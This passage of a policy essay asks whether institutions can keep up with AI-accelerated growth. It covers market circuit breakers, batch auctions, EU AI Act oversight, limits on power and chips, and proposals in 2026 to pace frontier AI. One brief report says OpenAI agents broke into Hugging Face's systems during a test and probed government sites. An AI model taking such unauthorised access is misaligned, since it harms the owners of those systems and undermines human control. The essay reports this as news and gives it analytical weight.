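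People can reduce the need for shutdowns by limiting what a failure can affect. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests giving AI agents separate markets, perhaps with their own currency, so that a crash there would do less damage to the ordinary economy. The separation can't be complete, because a fully separate market would be of no use to people. Catalini and colleagues recommend building agents that act more cautiously when oversight fails. For instance, a purchasing agent could keep reordering its usual supplies but stop accepting new suppliers. This would be safer than letting it run as normal or turning it off.

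### Advice and negotiation

Automated overseers can stop a transaction that breaks a rule, but people still have to make the rules. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose supporting them with AI tools that give advice and help people negotiate agreements. If AI speeds up technological change, officials could also use it to read, analyse and draft faster.

How much AI helps depends on which steps take the most time. Suppose an agency needs 30 months for a contested rule and spends 20 of them on research and drafting, which AI cuts to two. Public comment, negotiation and legal challenges still take ten months, so the rule takes a year. By the earlier test, in which a rule is out of date once the economy has doubled, agencies could then cope with output that doubles every year instead of every two and a half years. Even if research and drafting were instant,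 the rule would still take ten months. To go faster than that, people would have to spend less time consulting one another or let AI agents do some of the consulting for them.

AI agents could exchange thousands of offers while two people were still arranging a meeting. *Virtual Agent Economies* calls this high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency trading. These negotiations might find deals that people would miss. In one of the paper's examples, two travellers want the same holiday home. One traveller's agent gives way in return for a payment, which the traveller can spend on something they want more.

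But the paper also cites early evidence that more capable agents win better deals for their users. A rich company could therefore gain at the expense of people with cheap assistants, and faster bargaining would give it more chances to do so. The paper suggests giving every user the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources, but notes that a more capable agent could still bid more skilfully.

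Negotiating agents could also make agreement harder. According to Hadfield and Koh, people often do better when someone less desperate for a deal bargains for them, and people could design an AI agent to hold out as firmly as they like. Suppose a deal would give two firms $100 to divide. If each firm tells its agent to accept nothing below $60, they get no deal and lose the $100, however fast their agents negotiate. Two governments could fail to agree on a treaty for the same reason.

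Advice is also hard to check if its results take years to appear. An official can easily verify that an adviser has summarised a report correctly, but not that its plan for the next decade is wise. She could find some errors by asking two different systems for a plan and studying where they disagree, but the calculation about overseers applies to advisers too. If most governments consulted the same model, they could all make the same mistake at once, and none could learn from another's failure or success.

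### Rules that act without a meeting

People can also save time by deciding in advance what should happen when conditions change. Congress used to pass a new law every time it raised Social Security pensions to keep up with prices. Since 1975, they have risen automatically with inflation. Trading halts in markets work similarly.

A well-chosen rule can keep working at almost any rate of growth. If a law promises every citizen $1,000 a month, legislators must keep raising the amount as the economy grows or people's share of output will shrink. If it promises them a fixed share of output, the payments double whenever output doubles. The law would still depend on honest measurement of output, and firms would have a reason to hide theirs.

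Rules that depend on a warning sign are harder to design. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government automatically send people money when the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. A rise of that size had been a reliable sign of recession. Unemployment rose that much in the summer of 2024, but the economy kept growing for the rest of the year. Unneeded payments would have done limited harm, but a similar false alarm could do serious harm if the rule closed banks or cut off power.

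Such warning signs would probably become unreliable sooner in a fast-changing economy, because they are based on past conditions that no longer hold. Legislators could limit the damage by giving each rule an expiry date and letting officials suspend it. Both safeguards would still take human time, but much less than having people decide every case.

### The decisions that remain

If overseers and advisers worked well, people would spend little time on ordinary transactions. They would still have to decide what the economy is for, how much risk to accept and who should pay when something goes wrong. Catalini and colleagues expect people to keep three kinds of work: checking and taking responsibility for important results, settling conflicts between values, and dealing with situations where nobody has a reliable measure of success.

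Checking may be the least secure of these roles. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which several decision-makers handle a case in turn, and each may correct an error or introduce a new one. Whoever has the highest ratio of the first chance to the second should go last. For example, an official who corrects 60 percent of errors and spoils 3 percent of good decisions has a ratio of 20. A program that corrects 90 percent and spoils 1 percent has a ratio of 90, so the program should go last. They also cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone did better than people and AI together.

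But this reasoning applies only when there is a right answer. A program may become better than any person at judging whether the glove supplier is a fraud, and people would then lose little by letting it decide. It can't determine in the same way how long hospitals should go without gloves to prevent a fraud, because that depends on how much people mind a shortage compared with a fraud. Someone has to make that choice on people's behalf and answer to those it affects.

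One such choice can govern a billion similar orders, but people would have to keep making new choices as new kinds of goods, risks and conflicts appeared. Automated oversight would therefore help people keep up mainly with familiar activity, provided the overseers don't all fail together.

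## Do speed limits work in financial markets?

People can use automated systems to try to keep up with fast markets, but they can also slow the markets down. US stock exchanges have had rules for this since 1988 and have revised them several times after they didn't work as intended. The rules range from closing the whole market for the day to delaying an order by a few hundred millionths of a second.

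### Stopping the whole market

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6 percent. The exchanges responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. The current rules compare the S&P 500 index every second with the previous day's close. If the index falls 7 percent, trading in all US shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The first two halts can each happen once a day, and only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. Traders can place and withdraw orders during most of a halt, and each share then reopens with an auction.

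The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and the industry's own regulator wrote with advice from large trading firms, gives the history of these triggers. The first halt came on 27 October 1997. The triggers were then fixed point drops in the Dow, and share prices had risen so much that a fall of only 4.5 percent set off the first one. Trading resumed half an hour later, the Dow dropped another 200 points, and the second trigger closed the market for the day with a loss of 7.2 percent.

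Staff at the SEC concluded that the triggers were too low. The market had fallen by 4.5 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign in 1997 that buyers were running out. The first halt may have encouraged selling, because the second trigger was so close and would close the market until the next day. In 1998 the exchanges raised the triggers to 10, 20 and 30 percent. These proved too high in the crash of May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 percent without setting off a halt. The exchanges therefore adopted the present triggers in 2012.

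### Four days in China

China introduced a circuit breaker on 4 January 2016 with almost the same triggers that had failed in New York in 1997. According to the Chennai Centre for China Studies, a 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move stopped it for the rest of the day.

China's market reached both circuit-breaker triggers on the rule's first day. CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016) puts the first halt at about 1:13 p.m. and says the market plunged as soon as trading resumed. On 7 January the market shut 29 minutes after it opened, according to *Circuit breakers*, an article from CISI, a finance professional body. The 15-minute halt took up about half of that time. Regulators then suspended the rule, which had lasted four trading days.

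CISI explains why the prospect of a halt might make people sell. After a fall of 4 percent, shareholders know they may soon be unable to sell, so some sell at once, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. China's triggers were so close together that the effect had little time to fade. Once prices had fallen 5 percent, a further fall of only 2.1 percent closed the market, whereas in the United States prices have to fall another 6.5 percent after the first halt to cause the second.

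*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the magnet effect from a mathematical model of investors who know that a halt is possible. In the model, prices swing more and trading increases as the market nears the trigger, which makes a halt more likely. According to MIT Sloan, a circuit breaker in the model generally lowers prices overall. Investors can end up worse or better off with one. Chen and colleagues found support for the model in market data.

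Studies of China's circuit breakers disagree. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed prices' adjustment to news. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* reports no magnet effect between the two triggers. The question is hard to settle with so few cases. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, analysed more than 30 million observations, but all concern the same four halts. Prices might have kept falling on both days without any circuit breaker.

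### March 2020

The revised US rule had its first real use in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The table uses the Working Group's figures, with each fall measured from the previous day's close.

| Date | Time of the 7 percent halt | Largest fall that day | Change at the close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | −12% |
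| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt but never reached the second trigger. The mechanics worked well. Before each halt, staff from the exchanges and regulators joined a conference call and stayed on it until every share had reopened. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and all the shares in the S&P 500 were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The weakest part was the futures exchange in Chicago, where staff had to stop trading by hand after hearing about the halt on the call. They were about a minute late each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

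It is less certain that the halts calmed investors. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group thinks they did because prices swung less after trading resumed, but prices might have steadied anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a comparison group to estimate the halts' effect. It finds that prices swung more immediately after reopening, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, which suggests that the halts gave buyers time to arrive.

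The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, also studied the four halts and concluded that circuit breakers are effective tools for managing volatility (*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*). According to the summary in John Lothian News, traders held back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect, and trading costs fell afterwards. Investment Executive, however, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

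The Working Group found no magnet effect either, but part of its reasoning is weak. It noted that the index kept falling after the 7 percent halts and settled at levels unrelated to either trigger. But a magnet effect would show up in the minutes before a halt, and on 16 March only one second of trading preceded it. Better evidence comes from 11 March, when the index fell 6.1 percent and then reversed without reaching the 7 percent trigger. The exchanges also have an interest in showing that their safeguards work. BloombergQuint's *Circuit Breakers* is less favourable, reporting that most academic studies consider halts prudent but offer little evidence that they reduce price swings after trading resumes.

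### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

A market-wide halt doesn't help when a single share collapses on its own, so since the crash of 2010 US exchanges have also used price bands, under a rule called limit up-limit down. The exchanges calculate each share's average price over the previous five minutes and reject trades too far above or below it. The usual band is 5 percent for large companies and 10 percent for most smaller ones, so a large company's share that has averaged $100 can usually trade only between $95 and $105. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes and restarts with an auction.

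The rule had its first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, after share prices had fallen around the world. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that before regular trading began, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 had dropped more than 5 percent, and the matching futures contract had fallen to its 5 percent limit, below which it could not trade. The bands then paused trading 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in just 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that investors buy and sell like shares.

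An exchange-traded fund normally costs about as much as the shares it owns. If it gets cheaper, trading firms buy the fund and sell the shares until the gap closes. But that morning, other safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of trading in nearly half of the shares owned by such funds. The trading firms couldn't tell what the funds were worth or sell the shares to protect themselves. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, as saying that some funds traded at "sharp discounts" to the value of what they owned.

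The bands then slowed the recovery. If nobody traded a fund in its opening auction, the exchanges used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell as its starting price. Suppose a fund is worth $47, but the best offer to buy is $20 and the best offer to sell is $48. The midpoint is $34. With the 10 percent band then in use for large securities at the opening, nobody could pay more than $37.40, so buyers who tried to bring the price back to $47 set off a pause. If the fund reopened at the top of the old band each time, it would need three pauses before the band included $47. The products that paused that day did so about three times on average.

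In July 2016, the exchanges replaced that midpoint with the previous day's closing price. By then, the SEC notes, their analysis had shown that most pauses affected securities with no trade in the opening auction. But unopened shares can't explain all the disruption, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung widely, although every Nasdaq share had opened on time. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), writing for the fund company BlackRock in *US Equity Market Structure*, point out that the market worked for most of the day and that the trouble came in the first hour. BlackRock sells many of these funds, but its account fits the other evidence. A pause that was sensible for one share made another security harder to price, much as individual firms' safety pauses had removed buyers in 2010.

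### A delay of 350 millionths of a second

IEX, a US exchange since 2016, delays each incoming order by 350 millionths of a second, even when prices are stable. Most of the delay comes from sending the order through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. IEX's own computers receive prices from other exchanges without this delay.

Suppose an investor has told IEX to buy shares at the highest price buyers are offering on other exchanges, currently $10.00. That price falls to $9.95. A fast trader sees the change and sends an order to sell to the investor at $10.00. While the order is still in the cable, IEX learns of the change and lowers the investor's price to $9.95. The fast trader can no longer sell to the investor for 5 cents more than buyers elsewhere are offering.

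IEX's delay protects only orders whose prices the exchange adjusts itself. If an investor has to cancel an ordinary order, the cancellation goes through the same cable as a fast trader's order. The cable delays both equally, so whichever was first before the delay is still first after it.

Unequal delays change which traders profit, so they attract complaints. In 2020 the SEC allowed IEX to offer an order whose price moves automatically when a formula predicts that the market is about to shift. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the decision, but a US court upheld it in 2022.

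In 2015, the Canadian exchange Alpha began delaying most orders by one to three thousandths of a second but let firms place and withdraw certain standing offers immediately. A firm could see a large purchase begin on other exchanges and withdraw its offer on Alpha while the buyer's order was still waiting. This protects the firm from a loss but deprives the buyer of an offer that seemed available. Researchers at the Bank of Canada found no effect on trading costs across the Canadian market, though others have argued that the delay raised costs on competing exchanges.

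### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) propose a more thorough remedy in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. They argue that traders race to reach outdated offers because exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. The first trader to reach such an offer gets all the profit, however small the lead. The firm that made the offer usually loses, because its withdrawal has to arrive before any rival's attempt to trade. Against nine equally fast rivals, it succeeds only one time in ten. Firms protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive for ordinary investors.

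Faster technology doesn't end the race to trade first. In a 2013 version of their paper on high-frequency trading, Budish and colleagues compared a fund and a futures contract that both track the S&P 500. Their prices move together from minute to minute but are almost unrelated over a millisecond, because news reaches one before the other. This created about 1,000 chances to profit each day, worth roughly $75 million a year in total. Between 2005 and 2011, the time a typical chance lasted fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each one hardly changed. One company spent an estimated $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made the cable obsolete.

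Every firm would save money if none invested in speed, but each gains by being slightly faster than the others. The directors in Critch's production web, who all wanted to keep their check-ins, faced the same problem.

Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects sealed orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and treats them as if they arrived at the same time. It then finds the price at which the most shares can change hands, and everyone who trades pays or receives that price. Unfilled orders carry over to the next auction unless the trader withdraws them.

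Suppose a slow firm offers 1,000 shares at $10.01, and news raises their value to $10.10. A fast firm's order to buy takes one thousandth of a second to arrive, and the slow firm's order to cancel its offer takes two thousandths. When trading is continuous, the fast firm gets the shares and gains 9 cents on each, or $90, at the slow firm's expense. If both firms then make their equipment ten times faster, the fast firm still arrives first and gains $90.

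In a batch auction, the slow firm can withdraw in time unless the batch closes during the fast firm's short lead. If the news arrives at a random moment, the chance of this is

length of the lead / length of the batch

| Fast firm's lead | Average gain when trading is continuous | Average gain with a batch every tenth of a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 thousandth of a second | $90 | 90 cents |
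| 1 ten-thousandth | $90 | 9 cents |
| 1 millionth | $90 | less than a tenth of a cent |

With a second fast firm, even these small gains mostly disappear. Since arriving first no longer helps, the two fast firms outbid each other for the slow firm's shares until the price is close to $10.10. The slow firm then gets nearly the full value of its shares.

Budish and colleagues also expect batch auctions to make markets more stable. Exchanges' computers could finish one set of orders before starting the next, programmers would have less reason to skip error checks to save time, and regulators would have a clearer record of what happened when. These benefits are plausible, but their model doesn't include them. The model also assumes that everybody sees the same news. If some investors know things that others don't, the firms that quote prices may be able to charge more in a batch auction than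 in continuous trading, so batch auctions are not certain to be better.

Exchanges have little experience with batch trading as a replacement for continuous trading. Cboe has run auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second in Europe since 2015, but alongside continuous markets. Taiwan's stock exchange traded in batches for decades before switching to continuous trading in March 2020. The switch came during the worst of the pandemic's market turmoil, so a simple comparison of trading before and after would be weak evidence about batches.

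### Other exchanges and other hours

An exchange that slows trading on its own may lose business to others. During the crash of 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares while other exchanges carried on. Exchanges also have a commercial reason to keep trading fast, because fast firms pay them for quick connections and data. During the trading day, market-wide halts prevent trading from moving between US exchanges by stopping them all at once. IEX, a slower exchange, has survived alongside faster ones, but it handles only a small share of US trading.

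Coordination between futures and shares was incomplete in March 2020. Before the opening on 9, 12 and 16 March, the main futures contract was stuck at its limit of 5 percent below the previous close, while investors could still trade funds that track the same index. On 16 March, the price of the largest of these funds moved within a range of almost 10 percent before regular trading began. In October 2020, the futures exchange widened its overnight limit to 7 percent to match the fall that first halts share trading. It also arranged to reopen futures ten minutes into a market-wide halt, five minutes before shares, so that share traders would have a price to go by.

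Longer trading days widen the gap in coverage. In November 2024, the SEC approved 24X, an exchange that planned to trade US shares 23 hours a day on weekdays, and the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq have announced plans for days of 22 hours or more. The 7 and 13 percent halts apply for just under six hours. On a 23-hour day, shares could trade for 17 hours without them, mostly at night, when there are fewer buyers to absorb a sudden sale. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* argues for also coordinating halts in shares and futures before the market opens. The gap it describes is real, though Optiver is a trading firm and would benefit from being able to trade both at once.

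Without planned halts, a market may stop in a less orderly way. On 5 August 2024, heavy selling overwhelmed Blue Ocean, a platform for trading US shares at night, and customers in South Korea had their trades cancelled. The official inquiry into the 1987 crash had warned about this, preferring halts designed in advance to the "unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

### What people can do in fifteen minutes

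A halt is most useful when people can find out something important before it ends. Staff can check in five minutes whether a price is a typing error or a data feed has failed. Fifteen minutes is enough for investors to notice that a sound company's shares are cheap and place an order. Investors bought hard-hit shares after the halts of March 2020, which suggests that some of them used the time this way.

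But a 15-minute pause was too short for investors to learn how long the pandemic would last. On Sunday 15 March, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero. Regular trading had been closed since Friday, so investors had far longer to think than any circuit breaker gives them, but the index still fell 7 percent within about a second of opening on Monday. It rose 6 percent on Tuesday, after the Federal Reserve announced a lending programme and the government backed direct payments to households. Hui Chen, who worked on the model of the magnet effect, asked whether it was necessary to pause the market so often when the bad news was real.

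The halts have also become shorter. The first trigger stopped trading for an hour in 1988 and for half an hour from 1996. In 1998 the exchanges went back to an hour for falls before 2 p.m., but since 2012 the halt has lasted 15 minutes. The exchanges justified the 1996 cut by pointing to better technology for handling high order volumes. That makes sense if the halt is meant to collect orders for an auction, but if it is meant to give people time to read reports or reach agreements, they don't do either four times as fast as they did in 1988.

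IEX's delay and batches of a tenth of a second are too short for a person to press a button, let alone think. Batches could still remove most of the reward for being slightly faster, which halts don't do. Circuit breakers give people time, but it helps only if they can learn something and act on it before trading resumes, and if most trading has really stopped.

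## Could a whole economy be held to a speed that people can follow?

US exchanges can all halt share trading at once because they follow the same rule and watch the same index. A whole economy has no such mechanism, so a government that wanted growth slow enough for people to follow would have to restrain something it can observe, such as particular decisions, large transactions, the supply of power and computing chips, or the development of AI.

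### Required human approval

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to keep people involved in automated decisions. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or keeps a power grid safe. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, overrule them and stop them. The Act requires human approval before action for only one use, identifying someone in a crowd by face. Two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border officials.

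Article 14 therefore mostly requires people to supervise automated decisions rather than approve each one, and it would hardly slow an economy. If a bank's software decided 10,000 loan applications a day, one trained employee with a stop button could probably satisfy the rule. If the law required a person to approve every loan, at five minutes each, the bank would need about 100 people, and twice as many each time its business doubled.

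Gardhouse and colleagues judge even the milder rule poorly suited to AI agents, which firms buy so that work can go on without people. A firm can obey the rule on paper by hiring someone to approve whatever the agent proposes. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk class. An agent that orders steel for a factory is probably outside it, although thousands of such agents could together move the price of steel. National authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this split could delay action. They also doubt that governments can pay for the expertise they need.

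The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for most uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than six and a half years before the first of these dates. An economy that doubled every year would grow about 100-fold in that time.

### Waiting before a deal

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 already requires firms that plan a large merger in the United States to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually at least 30 days, before they complete the deal. If either agency asks for more information, the firms must supply it and wait again, which often takes many months. The agencies receive about 2,000 notices in a typical year and ask for more information on only 2 or 3 percent of them.

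The rule covers deals above about $130 million, and that threshold rises each year with national output. If the economy doubled and deals doubled in size, the threshold would double too, and the agencies would have about as much work as before. If the economy doubled because there were twice as many deals of the same size, many of them would fall below the new threshold, and the companies wouldn't have to notify the agencies.

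A large merger is hard to hide, but firms can get much the same result without one. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its models without buying the company. Automated firms might not need to merge if they could coordinate through millions of contracts.

A government could extend the wait to ordinary purchases, for example by holding every order above $10 million for a week. The builders of a power station would order a week earlier. But a software agent could avoid the wait by splitting a $100 million order into 11 smaller ones in less than a second. Officials would then have to work out which orders belonged together, which would require knowing who controls each agent.

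### Power, land and chips

Limits on inputs spare officials from judging individual decisions. Suppose a government permits only enough new power stations to raise the electricity supply by 10 percent a year, and firms get 10 percent more output from each unit of electricity every year. Output then grows each year by

1.1 × 1.1 − 1 = 21 percent

and doubles in a little over three and a half years. By the earlier estimate, people's ordinary way of making rules could probably just cope with that. The limit would mainly slow heavy industry and new data centres. It would do little about software that already trades and negotiates, and firms might learn to use much less electricity once it became scarce.

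American voters have begun to limit computing in this way, though not to slow the economy. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in the November elections, and it describes public concern about the centres' use of energy and water. A developer who loses such a vote can try to build in another county or country.

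Chips are easier to control than land because few companies can make the best ones. The US government restricts their sale to China, though it licenses some exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped supply restricted chips to China. A company that can't import chips may also be able to rent them abroad. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, therefore wants limits on China's remote access to data centres as well, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

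### The price of a pause

All of these limits make someone wait, and the cost depends on how fast output would otherwise grow. Suppose output doubles every *T* months. If the economy stops growing for *W* months and then carries on at the same rate, output is lower than it would have been by

1 − 2^(−*W*/*T*)

| Length of pause | Doubling in 15 years | 3 years | 1 year | 3 months | 1 month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
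| 2 weeks | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 10% | 27% |
| 1 month | 0.4% | 1.9% | 5.6% | 21% | 50% |
| 3 months | 1.1% | 5.6% | 16% | 50% | 88% |
| 1 year | 4.5% | 21% | 50% | 94% | more than 99.9% |

A month's pause delays every later level of output by a month, however fast the economy is growing. If the whole world paused together, that delay would be the only economic loss.

A country that pauses while another keeps growing falls further behind when growth is faster. If one of two countries with equal output pauses for a month while the other keeps doubling every 15 years, it ends up with 49.9 percent of their combined output. If the other doubles every month, it ends up with a third, and after three such pauses it has a ninth. A government acting alone will therefore find a limit hardest to keep when growth is fastest, which is also when its people most need time to keep up. In one version of Critch's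 production web scenario, countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind.

The formula is based on all growth stopping, so it overstates the losses from most real limits. A limit on new data centres would still let builders finish steelworks and houses. Firms could also use the wait to train staff or fix faults, and then grow faster for a while.

### Hiding robots and hiding power stations

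Hanson doubted that governments could hold back machine labour for long. In IEEE Spectrum he considered laws that would ban robots, or allow only those that started out with enough wealth to live at leisure. He expected the profits from cheap robots to create a large black market unless there was "global and draconian enforcement", and he thought modest enforcement could sustain only modest restrictions.

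The table lends his argument some support. If one firm broke the law and doubled in size in a year while an equal rival obeyed and did not grow, the first would end up twice as large. Few fines would outweigh that, and the reward for cheating rises with the speed of growth.

But Hanson was thinking of machine minds that owners could copy cheaply, and those minds would need computers to run on. A few plants, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. They print the finest circuits with machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can build. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor supplies, and satellites can photograph its buildings and power lines. Smugglers might hide a thousand robots in warehouses, but they could hardly hide the mines, steelworks and power stations needed to double a country's output.

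A black market could defeat a rule about how a firm uses its software, but probably not a limit on the growth of heavy industry. Control over chips would weaken if more countries learned to make them or if machines needed far fewer of them. It also does nothing about a government that openly refuses to take part.

Governments might agree to a limit if each feared what would happen without one. The United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their nuclear missiles in 1972, partly because each could count the other's launchers from space. The decisions a ministry has handed to software are harder to count. Fear can also make rivals hurry. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does.

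### Slowing AI development in 2026

In 2026, several people and companies tried to slow the development of new AI models rather than the economy. Most of their proposals would let firms keep using existing models as fast as they liked. These attempts still matter because explosive growth would need better machines than today's, and because they show what happens when a competitor considers waiting.

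In July an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. The same month, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models in August. OpenAI paused training again in September, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, although the companies had no formal agreement.

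In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for pacing AI development, by which he meant giving companies time to make models safe, not stopping training. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with countries such as China. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

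The case for acting soon to slow down became stronger in November. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, describes a METR report which estimated that AI research at Anthropic had doubled in speed by October. METR thought the true speed could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times the old one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, though he still considered a pause "infeasible and undesirable". According to Diario TI, he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and regulators could block training or release if a model's safeguards hadn't kept up with its abilities. He prefers this to a cap on computing power but doesn't say where the thresholds should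 be.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version, with a 14-day wait that may get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei says no incident caused the delay.

A fixed wait is useful because it slows development more when development is faster. If a company finishes a better model every 180 days, a 14-day wait keeps each model out of research for 8 percent of the time before its successor arrives, and a 90-day wait keeps it out for half of that time. If the company speeds up to a new model every 60 days, each model is replaced before its 90-day wait ends, so the newest model never helps to build the next.

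But the rule exempts safety work, and a company could label research as safety work even if it also makes models more capable. To catch this, someone would have to see how the company divides its computing power. Kahn reports that Anthropic didn't let METR assess that division. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but finds that companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised. He also worries that companies could satisfy audits and risk reports without becoming safer.

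OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different limit in November. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says he wants leading companies to measure how well their models predict the next piece of a text. The companies would then have a shared number to check, and would agree not to pass a set score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But Pachocki concedes that better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company could keep the agreement and still race to build more capable models. He did not say what the first threshold should be, and no company is bound by one.

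### Who would follow

Anthropic's six-week delay shows why a company might not want to be the first to wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but less than a quarter of a seven-month lead over a Chinese one. A US law that made every American company wait could remove the larger problem, which is losing ground to American rivals.

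Congress may take up the question in January, when Democrats will have majorities in both houses. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some opponents want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

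President Trump has refused to slow AI. VOA quotes him as opposing "anything to control or stifle" it, though he also said that people have to watch it carefully. In September, the US and China nevertheless announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After Trump met President Xi in China in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI or how fast its economy grows.

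The United States might lose less by slowing alone than the two-country example suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They learn from American models, copy proven methods and avoid costly mistakes. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk expects that such a delay would roughly preserve the American lead, but that limits on computing would reduce it.

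This helps a leader whose rivals depend on copying it, but the estimate covers only AI models. A country that already had capable machines could keep building factories without copying anyone, so the two-country calculation would apply more fully to a race in physical output.

### Cures, exemptions and faster institutions

Delaying a cure by even a month would be fatal for some people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so delaying a general cure by a month would result in roughly 800,000 more deaths. A pause in AI development would cause that many deaths only if AI, rather than human trials, were holding up the cure.

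People can make up income lost during a short pause in growth. If output doubles every year, someone who would have had $50,000 a year has about $47,200 after a one-month pause and reaches $50,000 a month later. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that firms would lose little from slower AI development because they haven't yet absorbed the AI they have. It cites an estimate that generative AI accounted for only 5.7 percent of working hours in August 2025. At that level of use, slowing AI development would cost little, but this is a poor guide to the cost of limiting an economy in which machines did most of the work.

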